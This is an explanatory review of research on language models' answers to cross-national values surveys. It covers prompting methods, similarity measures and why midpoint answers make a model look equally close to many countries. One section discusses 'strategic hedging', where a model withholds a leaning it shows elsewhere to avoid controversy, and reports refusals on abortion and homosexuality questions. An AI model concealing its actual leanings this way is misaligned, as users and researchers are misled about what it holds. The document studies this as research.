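# Is apparent cultural evenhandedness in language models genuine pluralism or strategic hedging?

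## What does it mean for a model to look culturally evenhanded, and what could explain it?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have users all over the world who disagree about religion, family, authority and sex. To find out whose values a model's answers resemble, researchers give it questionnaires that survey organisations have already used in dozens of countries, and compare its answers with those from each country. Some models' answers are about equally close to those of many countries, which makes the models look culturally evenhanded. This could reflect pluralism, the ability to represent a range of human values, but a model can get the same result by keeping to the middle of the answer scale or by avoiding taking positions.

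Interviewers for the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and values, ask whether divorce can "always be justified, never be justified, or something in between", and people answer with a number from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). In the *World Values Survey* (2024) file for the Netherlands from the International Household Survey Network (IHSN), which catalogues survey data, the valid answers from 2022 average about 8.2. In IHSN's 2018 file for Pakistan, the average is about 2.3, and 64% of respondents chose 1. Both averages are unweighted, so they describe the people interviewed and only roughly the two populations. A model that answers 5 would be 3.2 points from the Dutch average and 2.7 from the Pakistani one, about as near to one country as to the other.

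Whole countries can also average 5. Egypt did in 2018, according to the counts in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023) file, but its respondents disagreed, with 20% choosing 1, 19% choosing 5 and 8% choosing 10. The model's 5, by contrast, is a single answer that could have several explanations.

### How researchers put a values survey to a model

*WorldValuesBench* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) reports that the seventh wave of the World Values Survey ran from 2017 to 2022 and reached 94,728 people in 64 countries or territories. An eighth wave began in January 2024, with fieldwork planned until 2026, but research on models still relies on the seventh. For example, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models on 101 questions from it. Other studies use the Integrated Values Surveys, which combine the World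 Values Survey with its European counterpart.

The questions differ in whether they allow a neutral answer. Some statements offer "neither agree nor disagree" as a middle option. Others give only four choices, two on each side, with no neutral option. The 1 to 10 scale has no neutral option either, because its midpoint is 5.5. A 5 is half a point towards "never", although it can look neutral.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, show how a survey of a model works. They gave five of OpenAI's GPT models ten questions. Each prompt opened with a sentence telling the model that it was an average human being answering a survey, followed by the question, the scale, and an instruction to reply with a number and no reasons. They set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to zero. For all but the oldest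 model, they repeated this with ten versions of the opening sentence (using phrases such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen") and averaged the results.

Several of these choices favour a bland answer or hide a varied one. A model restricted to replying with a number cannot answer "it depends on the marriage". At temperature zero, a model gives nearly the same reply each time, which hides any spread of views. Prompting a model to answer as an average human being or a world citizen arguably invites a middle position. Xu, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, instead tell the model that it is a real person with its own set of values, which is a different question. Among later studies, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) repeats the ten-question test with changes in the tone of the prompt, and *People Are Not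 Just Their Countries* (2026) puts each question from a European survey to each model 20 times.

Researchers also treat people who take no position differently from models that take none. Interviewers never read out "don't know" as an option, but they record it if someone says it, as 103 of the 2,145 people in the Dutch file did. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) follows standard practice and removes these answers before working out a country's views. A model that has no position but must give a number may well give a 5, and that 5 stays in the data as if it were an opinion.

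### From answers to a country similarity profile

After collecting the model's answers, the researcher scores the model against every country. These scores form the model's country similarity profile, which is flat if they differ little from country to country. Many profiles are not flat. On the cultural map that Tao and colleagues used, GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. A profile can also be flat across only some countries. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scores almost equally with the six countries closest to it, although those six differ somewhat from one another.

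The meaning of a score depends on what the researcher compares. The simplest measures use the distance between answers. Xu and colleagues measure how far the model's answers lie from each country's most common answer to every question. Tao and colleagues first condense the ten answers into a position on a map with two axes (survival to self-expression values, and traditional to secular values), then measure the straight-line distance between the model and the country.

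Other measures compare how answers are distributed across the options. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) compares the probability that the model assigns to each option with the share of people who chose it. It uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options. Zhao and colleagues object that this distance therefore scores a near miss as badly as an answer from the opposite end of the scale, and they use a measure that counts how far answers would have to move for the two distributions to match.

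A third approach looks at correlation across questions. People who reject divorce may tend to reject abortion too, and *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) checks whether a model's answers correlate in the same way people's do. A model that gives the same number for every question shows no such correlation, even if its answers are close to the human averages.

Some researchers also treat the spread of the scores as a measure of bias. *CultureBank* (2024) calculates how much similarity varies across countries and treats less variation as "more balanced". The prompts in that test named the country each time, so a small spread meant that the model imitated different countries about equally well (or equally badly). When the prompt names no country, a small spread is much weaker evidence of balance, because the model gives only one set of answers and the same answer,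 such as a 5, is compared with every country's.

### Four ways to arrive at a 5

The simplest explanation for a middle score is that the model holds a moderate position. Many people think divorce is right in some circumstances and wrong in others, and they can express that with a middle score. If a model's 5 reflects such a view, the model should be able to state the circumstances, and its answer should stay the same when the question is reworded or translated. Analysts disagree, though, about where the middle lies even for people's answers. King's College London counts 1 to 3 as "not justifiable" and 8 to 10 as "justifiable", which leaves 4 in between. Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025) puts 4 on the restrictive side.

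A model might instead reproduce a range of views in proportion to the people who hold them. If asked many times with random sampling, it would sometimes answer 1 and sometimes 10, and 5 would mainly be the average of its answers. Such an average can match almost nobody's view. When interviewers asked Americans in 2017 whether homosexuality is justifiable, 17% chose 1, 17% chose 5 and 35% chose 10, according to IHSN. The mean was about 6.5, but only 8% chose 6 or 7.

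The third explanation is that the model has a leaning and withholds it. Noncommitment is any answer that states no position: a midpoint, "it depends", a list of views without a conclusion, or a refusal. Hedging is noncommitment, or softened wording, by a model that shows a definite leaning when asked in another way. For example, a model is hedging if it answers 5 on the scale but sides with permissive views whenever it has to choose between two statements. One such discrepancy is weak evidence, since a forced choice makes even a respondent with no view pick something. The evidence is stronger if the same leaning appears in several formats that have little in common.

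Finally, a model may have no stable position, and its answer may depend on the test format or chance. The order of the options, the language of the prompt or the wording of an instruction could then change the answer, and a 5 in one test would predict little about the next. *Clash of Languages* (2026) gives some reason to take this seriously. It finds that models' political neutral point shifts with the language of the prompt, and that the gap between two languages can narrow or reverse from one topic to another, so no language has a fixed lean. The models may still have positions on some issues, but a "neutral" result in an English-language test may not carry over to the same model in Portuguese.

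None of the four explanations has to hold for the whole questionnaire. A model could have a moderate view of divorce, a hidden leaning on abortion and no stable view of the United Nations, and its profile would blend all three.

### Which pluralism?

The word "pluralistic" is also ambiguous. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of pluralism in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still uses their definitions. The three kinds lead to quite different answers to the divorce question.

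*Overton pluralism* means presenting the whole range of reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. On divorce, such an answer would set out religious objections, the case for personal freedom and the positions in between. Sorensen and colleagues accept that their definition needs long answers, which cannot fit into one digit. An Overton-pluralistic model may therefore answer 5 when a survey requires a number. They also see a danger of false balance if the range of reasonable views is badly chosen.

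*Steerable pluralism* is the ability to adopt a requested view faithfully. A model asked to answer as a typical person in the Netherlands should give a high rating on the scale, and a low one for Pakistan. This ability is separate from how the model answers when no country is named, so a flat profile there is not evidence for or against it.

*Distributional pluralism* means giving answers in the proportions found in a population. A model that matched Egypt would answer 1 about a fifth of the time and 5 about as often. The definition requires a target population, and Sorensen and colleagues ask what it should be for a general-purpose chatbot. Even if the target is everyone on earth, the profile need not be flat, because the model would be closest to countries whose internal disagreements resemble the world's.

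Alignment training, the later stage that makes a model follow instructions and conform to people's preferences, appears to reduce distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers before and after this stage with survey answers from three countries. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from the Japanese answers rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and nearly all the other models tested also moved away from the human distributions. The models' answers became less varied too. Lake and colleagues (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, interpret the loss of variety differently. They argue that after alignment training, a model puts into one long response the information it previously spread over many. If they are right, alignment training can make a model worse at mirroring a population in a multiple-choice survey but make its essays more balanced.

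*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that all three kinds in this scheme account too little for how values are organised and contested in a society, where power and institutions decide whose view counts. This criticism is fair and also applies to country averages, but it does not help to decide what a 5 means.

### Habits of using a scale

People who hold the same views often use an answer scale differently. A response style is a habit of using the scale in a certain way, whatever the question asks. Midpoint responding is choosing the middle of the scale more often than the questions warrant. Extreme responding is choosing the ends regardless of content. Acquiescence is agreeing with statements regardless of what they say. Scale compression is reporting positions as closer to the middle than they are, such as giving a 6 for a view that deserves an 8.

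Midpoint responding and scale compression can both flatten a profile, but only compression preserves the order of the answers. A model that compresses the scale still rates divorce as more justifiable than bribery, though by a smaller margin, whereas a model that always chooses the midpoint rates them the same.

### Holding back, and holding back strategically

To show that a model is hedging, a researcher has to find a leaning that its noncommittal answer left out. To show that the hedging is strategic, the researcher must also find that it varies with the audience, the sensitivity of the topic or the expected consequences, or that the model was trained to hedge in order to avoid controversy. Strategic hedging doesn't require a conscious plan on the model's part, since a developer's policy of avoiding political trouble, trained into the model, is enough.

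A model that gives 5s on both abortion and the importance of leisure probably has a habit of choosing the middle. Strategy is a better explanation if the model answers plainly about leisure but gives middle answers on abortion. Tao and colleagues found a small instance of topic sensitivity when they asked models to answer as people from particular countries. Only GPT-3.5-turbo refused, and only on homosexuality and abortion, with 30 refusals in 1,070 attempts on the abortion question. Those refusals vary with the sensitivity of the subject, but they reveal no leaning, so they count as noncommitment and not yet as hedging.

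Researchers also have a practical reason to avoid sensitive questions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* warns that some survey questions are more likely to trigger refusals, particularly in models trained heavily on human feedback. Leaving those questions out makes the data cleaner, but it also removes the ones on which strategic hedging would be easiest to see.

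## How evenly do current models match the values of different countries?

Most tested models do not match the values of different countries equally well. Their answers are usually closest to those of people in rich, mostly Western countries. But on individual topics, the same models give moderate answers to many questions and firm, one-sided answers to a few.

### Which countries do models match best?

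Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models on a map of the values of 107 countries and territories. The models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and four of them (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o) were furthest from Jordan. The five models were released between 2020 and 2024 and are no longer current, but later studies have found a similar tilt with other models, questions and measures.

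*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) collected 332,640 answers from ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Of its 63 items, 39 came from the World Values Survey and 24 from Geert Hofstede's Values Survey Module, which scores countries on six dimensions, such as individualism. The researchers asked every item in 11 languages, each paired with one country. For prompts that named no country and asked for a reply "from the perspective of a human", they calculated how strongly the models' answers to 23 World Values Survey questions correlated with each country's average answers.

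*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* covers more countries (66) and more questions (144), and its eight models include a newer one, GPT-5. Each model assigns a percentage to every answer option instead of picking one, and a score from 0 to 1 measures how closely those percentages match a country's.

Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues gave Hofstede's questionnaire to five American and five Chinese models (*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, 2025). They told each model to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries, in each of 20 languages. Their results therefore describe how well models imitate people from these countries, and only indirectly how models answer by default.

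| Study | Models | Measure | Closest match | Worst match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tao and colleagues | GPT-4 | Distance on the cultural map (lower is closer) | Australia, 0.86 | Jordan, 4.19 |
| *LLMs and Cultural Values* | Average of ten | Correlation (higher is closer) | Germany, 0.75 | India, 0.10 |
| *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* | DeepSeek-R1 | Similarity of percentages (higher is closer) | United States, 0.897 | Egypt, 0.786 |
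| Sukiennik and colleagues | Average of ten | Deviation ratio, explained below (higher is better) | United States, 1.99 | Bangladesh, 0.59 |

None of the four studies reports how often models chose the middle of a scale. Their results can show whether a model leans toward some countries' values, but cannot be used to distinguish a moderate model from one that tends to choose the midpoint regardless of the question.

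The gaps in the table are hard to compare with one another, partly because they depend on the choice of questions. DeepSeek-R1's scores for the United States and Egypt differ by only 0.11, while the correlations for Germany and India differ by 0.65. *LLMs and Cultural Values* dropped questions on which countries hardly differ, such as the importance of family, because a correlation needs variation. This makes the remaining differences between countries more prominent. A model can easily match every country on the dropped questions, so a questionnaire that keeps them produces more similar scores across countries.

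Countries' values are also more alike than one might expect. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, compared countries by the share of people in favour of various things, and found that most pairs correlated at between 0.7 and 0.95. A model that matched one country perfectly would therefore score well with many others. This helps to explain why Japan is among the countries that the ten models matched best, along with Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. People in those four countries give similar answers to the 23 questions, so a model close to one of them will tend to be close to the rest.

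Correlation also doesn't measure how strong the answers are. If a model moved all its answers halfway to the middle of the scale, its correlation with every country would stay the same. The 0.75 for Germany means that the models tend to rate issues high or low where Germans do, though their answers may be weaker or stronger than the Germans'.

Still, the tilt is unlikely to be the result of one particular prompt. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* repeated its test with the answer options shuffled, with fewer worked examples in the prompt, and with different percentages in those examples. For every model, the correlation between the new and original country scores was above 0.96. The developer's nationality doesn't fully explain the tilt either, since Sukiennik and colleagues found that Chinese models matched the United States better than they matched China.

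### Is the models' middle ground the human average?

Sukiennik and colleagues describe the models' answers as a "moderate cultural middle ground". The models' scores clustered near the middle of almost every dimension, whichever country they were supposed to imitate. India had the smallest gap between the models' scores and the real ones, but the researchers call this incidental. India is close to the average of the 20 countries, so a model that always gives middling answers will score near India even without any information about Indian values.

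The deviation ratio was designed to correct for this. It divides the distance between a country's real scores and the average of all the countries by the models' error for that country, so a model that gave the average for every country would score exactly 1. Only five of the 20 countries scored above 1 (the United States, Germany, Japan, India and Spain). For the other 15, the average would have been closer to the country's real scores than the models' imitations were.

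*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* reaches a similar result without asking the model to imitate anyone. It averages human answers from all its countries and scores this average against each country. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the human average for the United States and better for some developed countries, but worse for most countries, especially Myanmar, Egypt and Libya. The average is a demanding benchmark because pooling the answers places it close to many countries, but a model that represented the middle of world opinion should come near it. DeepSeek-R1 instead leans towards the United States and some other developed countries.

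A middling score on one of Hofstede's dimensions is poor evidence that a model gave middling answers. Each score comes from two pairs of questions. The formula subtracts one answer from the other in each pair, weights the two differences and adds a constant. A model that answers 3 on all four five-point questions therefore gets the same score as a model that answers 1 on all four, because the differences are zero in both cases.

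*LLMs and Cultural Values* does not compare models' dimension scores directly with countries' scores, because the published country scores include unreported constants. Researchers who measure these distances have to choose their own constants, and a different choice would move a model closer to some countries and further from others. Relying on answers to single questions is safer.

### Neutral on many questions, one-sided on a few

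*LLMs and Cultural Values* gives results for single questions. It reports that the models' average answer was near the midpoint on 23 of the 63 items, just over a third, although it describes the models as fairly neutral on most topics. The table below shows some of the questions about whether an action is justifiable, where 1 means never, 10 means always and the midpoint is 5.5. The models' averages include prompts that named a country.

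| Action | People's average | Models' average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Casual sex | 3.86 | 5.47 |
| Abortion | 3.88 | 5.59 |
| Euthanasia | 4.38 | 5.67 |
| Homosexuality | 4.64 | 8.71 |
| Parents beating children | 2.58 | 1.40 |

On the first three, the models were almost exactly in the middle. On homosexuality they were far more accepting than people, and some models rarely gave less than a 10. They were even more uniform when choosing between protecting the environment and economic growth. They put the environment first in 98% of their answers, although most respondents in Egypt, Japan, Russia and the United States put the economy first. Models also chose tolerance as one of the most important qualities for children to learn in 92% of cases, compared with 64% for people, and almost never chose thrift.

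Averaging all this into one number would make the model look more moderate than it is, because firm answers in opposite directions would partly cancel out. Answers can also cancel out within a single question. When asked how important religion is, on a scale from 1 (very) to 4 (not at all), the models averaged 2.50. That is the midpoint of the scale, but no single answer could be 2.50 because the scale has no middle option. When the prompt was in English and named no country, GPT-4o averaged 1.50 and Alibaba's Qwen averaged 3.75, so the neutral figure partly reflects disagreement between models.

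Some middle values come from how researchers handle replies that don't give a single number. If a model answered "between 5 and 7", *LLMs and Cultural Values* recorded a 6. The paper also mentions a 2024 study by Zhong and colleagues that filled in a neutral 3 out of 5 for questions that models tended not to answer directly. Both are reasonable ways to keep the data complete, but the second records a missing answer as a moderate opinion.

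Models also sometimes answer as machines. When the prompt did not ask for a human perspective, GPT-4 rated leisure either 1 (very important) or 4 (not at all important), explaining the 4 by saying that an artificial intelligence does not need leisure time. Averaging those answers would give a meaningless 2.5. The researchers left these prompts out of their comparisons with countries, so their results depend on having told the models to answer as humans.

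When prompts named no country, the models gave abortion middling ratings that hardly changed from one language to another, although national averages range from 2.06 in Egypt to 7.64 in the Netherlands. Abortion also drew fewer valid replies than any other question except one about national pride. This fits a tendency to avoid the subject, and the researchers think the general pattern suggests "deliberate calibration towards centrist and/or inoffensive responses". Their data cannot confirm that explanation, because a model with moderate views on abortion could give the same ratings.

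Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, found a similar mixture in the older model GPT-4o-mini. They asked it whether various actions were justifiable, using the languages that survey interviewers had used in each country and repeating each question ten times per language. It almost always rated fare-dodging, tax cheating, benefit fraud and bribery as unjustifiable, and was stricter about them than people are. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce and euthanasia, its answers varied less than people's and clustered around the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. The paper is inconsistent about whether the model was stricter or more lenient than people elsewhere on these issues, so this report relies only on the clustering. On political violence, the model's answers varied more from country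 to country than people's did.

In that study, the model's answers varied least across countries on the questions where it took the firmest positions. It rated bribery 1 for almost every country, a view most people share. Matching countries equally well on such a question is not evidence of hedging or of special respect for cultural differences.

GPT-4's results were similarly mixed on the cultural map of Tao and colleagues. The model was close to the global average on the axis from traditional to secular values, but leaned clearly towards self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity and environmental protection. It would have looked balanced if only the first axis had been reported.

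### Are newer models more even?

GPT-4, an old model, is the clearest case of a model that matches different countries fairly evenly. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models with six countries on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, without telling the models which country to imitate. It added up the distances across the dimensions and counted a total below about 120 points as at least a "soft" match. GPT-4 matched every country except the United States, with distances of 88.5 for Iran, 95.1 for India, 99.8 for France and 111.2 for Japan.

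The newer models in the study matched the values of different countries less evenly. GPT-5 was 87.1 points from the United States, DeepSeek V3.1 was 52.1 and Claude Opus 4 was 114.2. None of the three came close to any other country. The DeepSeek models were furthest from China, at an average distance of more than 40 points per dimension. Mistral Large matched none of the six countries, which shows that a model can fail to favour any country by being far from all of them.

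These distances depend on Hofstede's constants, so the exact figures deserve little weight. GPT-4's results also suggest that flatness is not a fixed property of a model. On this questionnaire it was near five countries but not the United States, while on Tao and colleagues' map it was nearest to Australia, Iceland and New Zealand.

GPT-5 also had the highest average score in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, at 0.862, but the study found that every model's scores differed significantly between countries.

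Inconsistent answers can make a model look more even than it is. Rystrøm and colleagues asked models from Google and OpenAI to imagine the replies of ten survey respondents, and varied the wording of the request. The models' positions varied more across these wordings than human results do when researchers redraw the sample. Such random variation weakens a model's correlation with every country, which also narrows the gaps between countries. Some of a model's apparent evenness could therefore be noise, particularly in studies that ask each question only once or twice.

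GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 all date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently. Few of the models in these studies have a flat profile across a whole questionnaire, and GPT-4 has one on only one of two questionnaires. There is much stronger evidence that models give middling answers on particular topics, such as abortion, euthanasia and the role of government in the economy, but the same models take sides on homosexuality and the environment.

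## Why can a model that takes no position look close to every country?

When a model gives middling answers, as many do on abortion and euthanasia, it can score as fairly similar to countries that disagree with each other. Most similarity scores are calculated from the distance between two answers, and the middle of a scale is never very far from any other point on it.

### The arithmetic of a middle answer

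Suppose a survey has one question with a scale from 0 to 1, and a model's similarity to a country is 1 minus the distance between the model's answer and the country's average. A model that answers 0.5 scores at least 0.5 with every country, because no country's average is more than 0.5 away, whereas a model that answers 0 or 1 can score as low as 0. The table shows an example with two countries, one averaging 0.2 and the other 0.8.

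| Model's answer | Similarity to the country at 0.2 | Similarity to the country at 0.8 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 half the time, 0.8 half the time | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The model at 0.5 has a flatter profile and a higher average than the model at 0.9, but a flatter profile does not guarantee a higher average. Any model from 0.2 to 0.8 averages 0.7, including one that fully agrees with the country at 0.8, because moving closer to one country takes it equally far from the other. With more countries, the average similarity is highest at the median country, which has as many countries above it as below. A midpoint answer therefore does well on questions like divorce, where national averages lie on both sides of the middle, but badly on bribery, which people nearly everywhere reject.

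The last row of the table shows a model that expresses each country's view half the time. For either country, half its answers score 1.0 and the other half score 0.4, so it averages 0.7 with both, the same as the model that always answers 0.5. A model that always answers a given question the same way can also get this result on a longer questionnaire, if it sides with one country on half the questions and with the other on the rest. All three models have the same flat profile, but only the one that always answers 0.5 avoids taking positions.

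Some common scores favour the midpoint over a balanced set of firm positions. *CAReDiO* (2025), which proposes a method for training models to match particular cultures, uses a score from Xu and colleagues. The score combines all the answers into one straight-line distance, divides it by the largest possible distance and subtracts the result from 1. Straight-line distance involves squaring, so a few large misses lower the score more than many small ones with the same total. In the two-country example, the model that sides with each country on half the questions would score 0.58 with both, while the midpoint model would score 0.7.

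### What other measures pick up

Comparing a model with a country's average also ignores disagreement inside the country. Suppose half the people in a country answer 0 and the other half answer 1. One model always answers 0.5. Another, the replica, answers 0 and 1 equally often, as the population does. Matching the population in this way improves the replica's score on only some measures.

| What the researcher compares | Midpoint model | Replica |
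| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's average with the country's average | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Each of the model's answers with each person's answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The two distributions, by how far answers would have to move | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| The two distributions, by Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The replica in the second row gives exactly the right mixture of answers, but each answer matches only half the population and is as far as possible from the other half. Under this measure, no mixture can beat a model that always gives the median answer, because each answer is scored separately and none can do better than the median. Comparing a model with individual people therefore does not reward distributional pluralism. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports a related conflict in practice, in which changes that make simulated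 answers agree more often with individual people's answers can make the overall distribution of answers less realistic.

Measures that compare distributions distinguish the midpoint model from the replica here, but they would not help much if researchers had only the country's average or only one answer from the model. The Jensen-Shannon distance ignores the order of the options, so a model that always chooses the midpoint gets a similarity score of 0 with every country where nobody chooses it, whether people there answer just off the middle or at the ends. Its profile is then flat and low, rather than flat and fairly high.

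Different distribution measures can also give conflicting results. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) asked models to predict how security experts would answer a survey. The models looked very similar to the experts on a measure from the Jensen-Shannon family, but most did much worse on a chi-square score. Chi-square divides each squared error by the expected share, so errors on rare answers count heavily. The models predicted too large a share for options that few experts chose.

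Correlation across questions requires answers that vary, so it can't be calculated for a model that gives the same answer every time. If the model's answers varied slightly at random around the midpoint, their correlation with every country's answers would be close to zero. Correlation is therefore good at exposing a model that always answers in the middle, but it can't detect scale compression because it isn't affected by how strong the answers are.

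None of these measures is standard, and the choice among them affects the results. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* scored four small models with both mean squared distance, which uses the countries' averages, and Kullback-Leibler divergence, which uses the whole distribution of answers. Across countries, languages and prompts, the two measures agreed closely for Mistral's 7B model (correlation of 0.83) but only weakly for Llama 3 8B (0.28).

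### What happens when repeated answers become one

Many studies ask a model the same question several times, then reduce the replies to a single answer, which discards information that even a good measure can't recover. Suppose a model answers 0.2 in 11 of 20 runs and 0.8 in the other nine. The mean is 0.47, so the model looks moderate. A majority vote gives 0.2, so the model looks firmly committed to one side, though another 20 runs might put it on the other. Neither summary shows that the model gave two opposite answers.

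Some researchers instead use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next word. This takes little compute and gives repeatable results, but the most probable answer may be unlike most of the answers users would see. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* had Mistral's 7B model explain its reasoning before giving each score. The model's mean squared distance from American answers was 0.022 with random sampling and 0.188 with greedy decoding. The distance between the United States and Britain was 0.009, and the largest between any two countries in the study was 0.069, for Germany and Iran. So with random sampling the model was about as close to Americans as some other Western populations are, but with greedy decoding it was much further from Americans than Iranians are from Germans.

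Averaging over different wordings of a prompt reduces noise but can hide how much there was. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* measured how much each model's answers varied over repeated runs and over 30 versions of the prompt, then compared the total with the differences between models. The noise was larger than those differences in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. This doesn't necessarily mean that a model was erratic, because the differences are also small when the models largely agree. The paper's example of sensitivity to wording is Claude Sonnet 4.6 on whether homosexuality is justifiable. The model departed from what the paper treats as its usual answer in 25 of 29 versions of the prompt, although the standard deviation was only 1.23 points on the ten-point scale.

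### Ten models and 50,116 Europeans

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* is the most direct check of whether middling answers affect recent models' scores. It uses the European Social Survey's 2023 and 2024 interviews with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The researchers asked ten models 47 questions about values and opinions in English, counting Mistral Medium 3.5 twice because they ran it at two levels of reasoning effort. They asked each question 20 times and kept the most common answer.

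They then compared that answer with every respondent's and averaged the results by country and by social group. To score each question, they divided the distance between the two answers by the number of options and subtracted the result from 1. Dividing by the number of options, rather than by the largest possible distance, makes the scores somewhat higher than on the simple scale used above. Even opposite ends of a five-point scale score 0.2.

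The 47 questions made 53 items because three of them came in three versions each. The main comparison used only the 45 items that every model answered at least once. Most of the eight excluded items were about controversial topics or particular institutions, so the comparison leaves out some of the questions on which noncommitment was most obvious. Refusals on the remaining items don't lower a model's score. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest similarity score and also the highest rate of refusals and unusable replies, at 20.8% of all attempts.

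| Model | Overall similarity | Standard deviation between countries | Items with the same answer in every valid run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 0.708 | 0.0168 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.745 | 0.0205 | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.608 | 0.0231 | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.611 | 0.0234 | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.591 | 0.0247 | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.581 | 0.0249 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.699 | 0.0261 | 52% |
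| Mistral Medium 3.5, high effort | 0.584 | 0.0295 | 36% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, medium effort | 0.581 | 0.0296 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.703 | 0.0315 | 77% |

Mistral Large and Opus 4.7 have the two highest overall scores, and their similarity varies the least between countries. Frequent midpoint answers could produce this combination. Opus 4.6 doesn't fit the pattern, because it has the third-highest overall score but its similarity varies more between countries than any other model's.

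Country explained 7.3% of the variation in individuals' scores for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other models. Averaged over the ten models, similarity was highest for Sweden and lowest for Bulgaria, with a gap of 0.09. The spread between countries hardly changed when the researchers reweighted the respondents to make the countries more alike in education, income, religion and other characteristics, so differences in the make-up of national populations didn't account for much of it.

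To check whether people's use of the scale could explain the results, the researchers measured each respondent's extremeness, which is the average distance of their answers from the midpoint. They also created a synthetic model that always answers exactly at the midpoint. No real model could do this on every question, because 21 of them have six options and therefore no middle one.

A synthetic model that always answers at the midpoint takes no position, but it can still score clearly higher for some countries than for others. When researchers compare it with individual people, its similarity to a country depends on how extreme the answers there are. If everyone in one country answers 0.5, the model scores 1.0 on the simple scale. If half the people in another country answer 0 and half answer 1, it scores 0.5, even though the two countries have the same average answer.

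The researchers are only partly right to attribute differences in the synthetic model's scores to response style. People may choose the ends of a scale out of habit, perhaps a national custom, or because they hold strong views. Extreme answers alone don't show which reason applies.

The synthetic model's similarity varied between social groups, but not in the same pattern as the real models'. The researchers conclude that extremeness "does not explain the core of findings", although it could contribute to some of the differences, especially for models that tend to answer in the middle. Their argument is persuasive for the main findings, which are averages over ten models, but less so for the profile of any single model that strongly tends toward the midpoint. They also report the synthetic model's results by social group, such as education or religion, so these results are weak evidence about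 differences between countries.

The paper is inconsistent about which models have this tendency. The main text names Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, but the appendix names Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large, on the grounds that both scored clearly lower with people who gave more extreme answers.

The published tables don't settle the question. Two models that always answered at the midpoint would have identical scores with every respondent, and Mistral Large's spread between countries is closer to Opus 4.7's than to Opus 4.6's. This fits the main text, but the appendix describes a correlation that the researchers measured directly. Mistral Large is the only model described as favouring the middle in both the main text and the appendix.

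The researchers point out that a model answering at random would also score lower with more extreme people, so this pattern doesn't prove midpoint responding. On a finely divided scale from 0 to 1, random answers score 0.75 on average with a person at the midpoint and 0.5 with a person at either end. However, random answering is unlikely to explain the pattern for Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large, because both were consistent across runs on most items.

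This would be a more serious concern for DeepSeek V4, whose answers differed from its own majority vote about a quarter of the time. When the researchers redrew its 20 answers at random, the majority vote changed at least once on 23 of the 45 items, compared with four for Opus 4.6. Redrawing every model's answers this way noticeably changed their overall scores, but the differences between countries and between social groups remained stable.

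### Answers spread evenly over the options

A model can also average 0.5 by giving every option the same probability. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) found that many earlier models came close to doing so. They tested 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. For each question, they recorded the probability the model gave to the letter labeling each answer.

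The questions covered facts such as a person's sex and whether the person had given birth in the past year. Americans split almost evenly on the first, while most answer "no" to the second. The models without instruction training hardly reflected this difference. A model that spread its probability widely across the answers to one question tended to do so on the other.

The models also tended to pick whichever answer was labelled A. To correct for this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the answers in many different orders and averaged the results. A model that always picks A would then give "yes" and "no" 50% each, because each is labelled A half the time. After this correction, the models without instruction training gave nearly equal probability to every answer, whatever the question. Instruction-tuned models varied more, but were still closer to an even split than to the census.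 GPT-4 resembled the American population most, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only six of the 25 questions.

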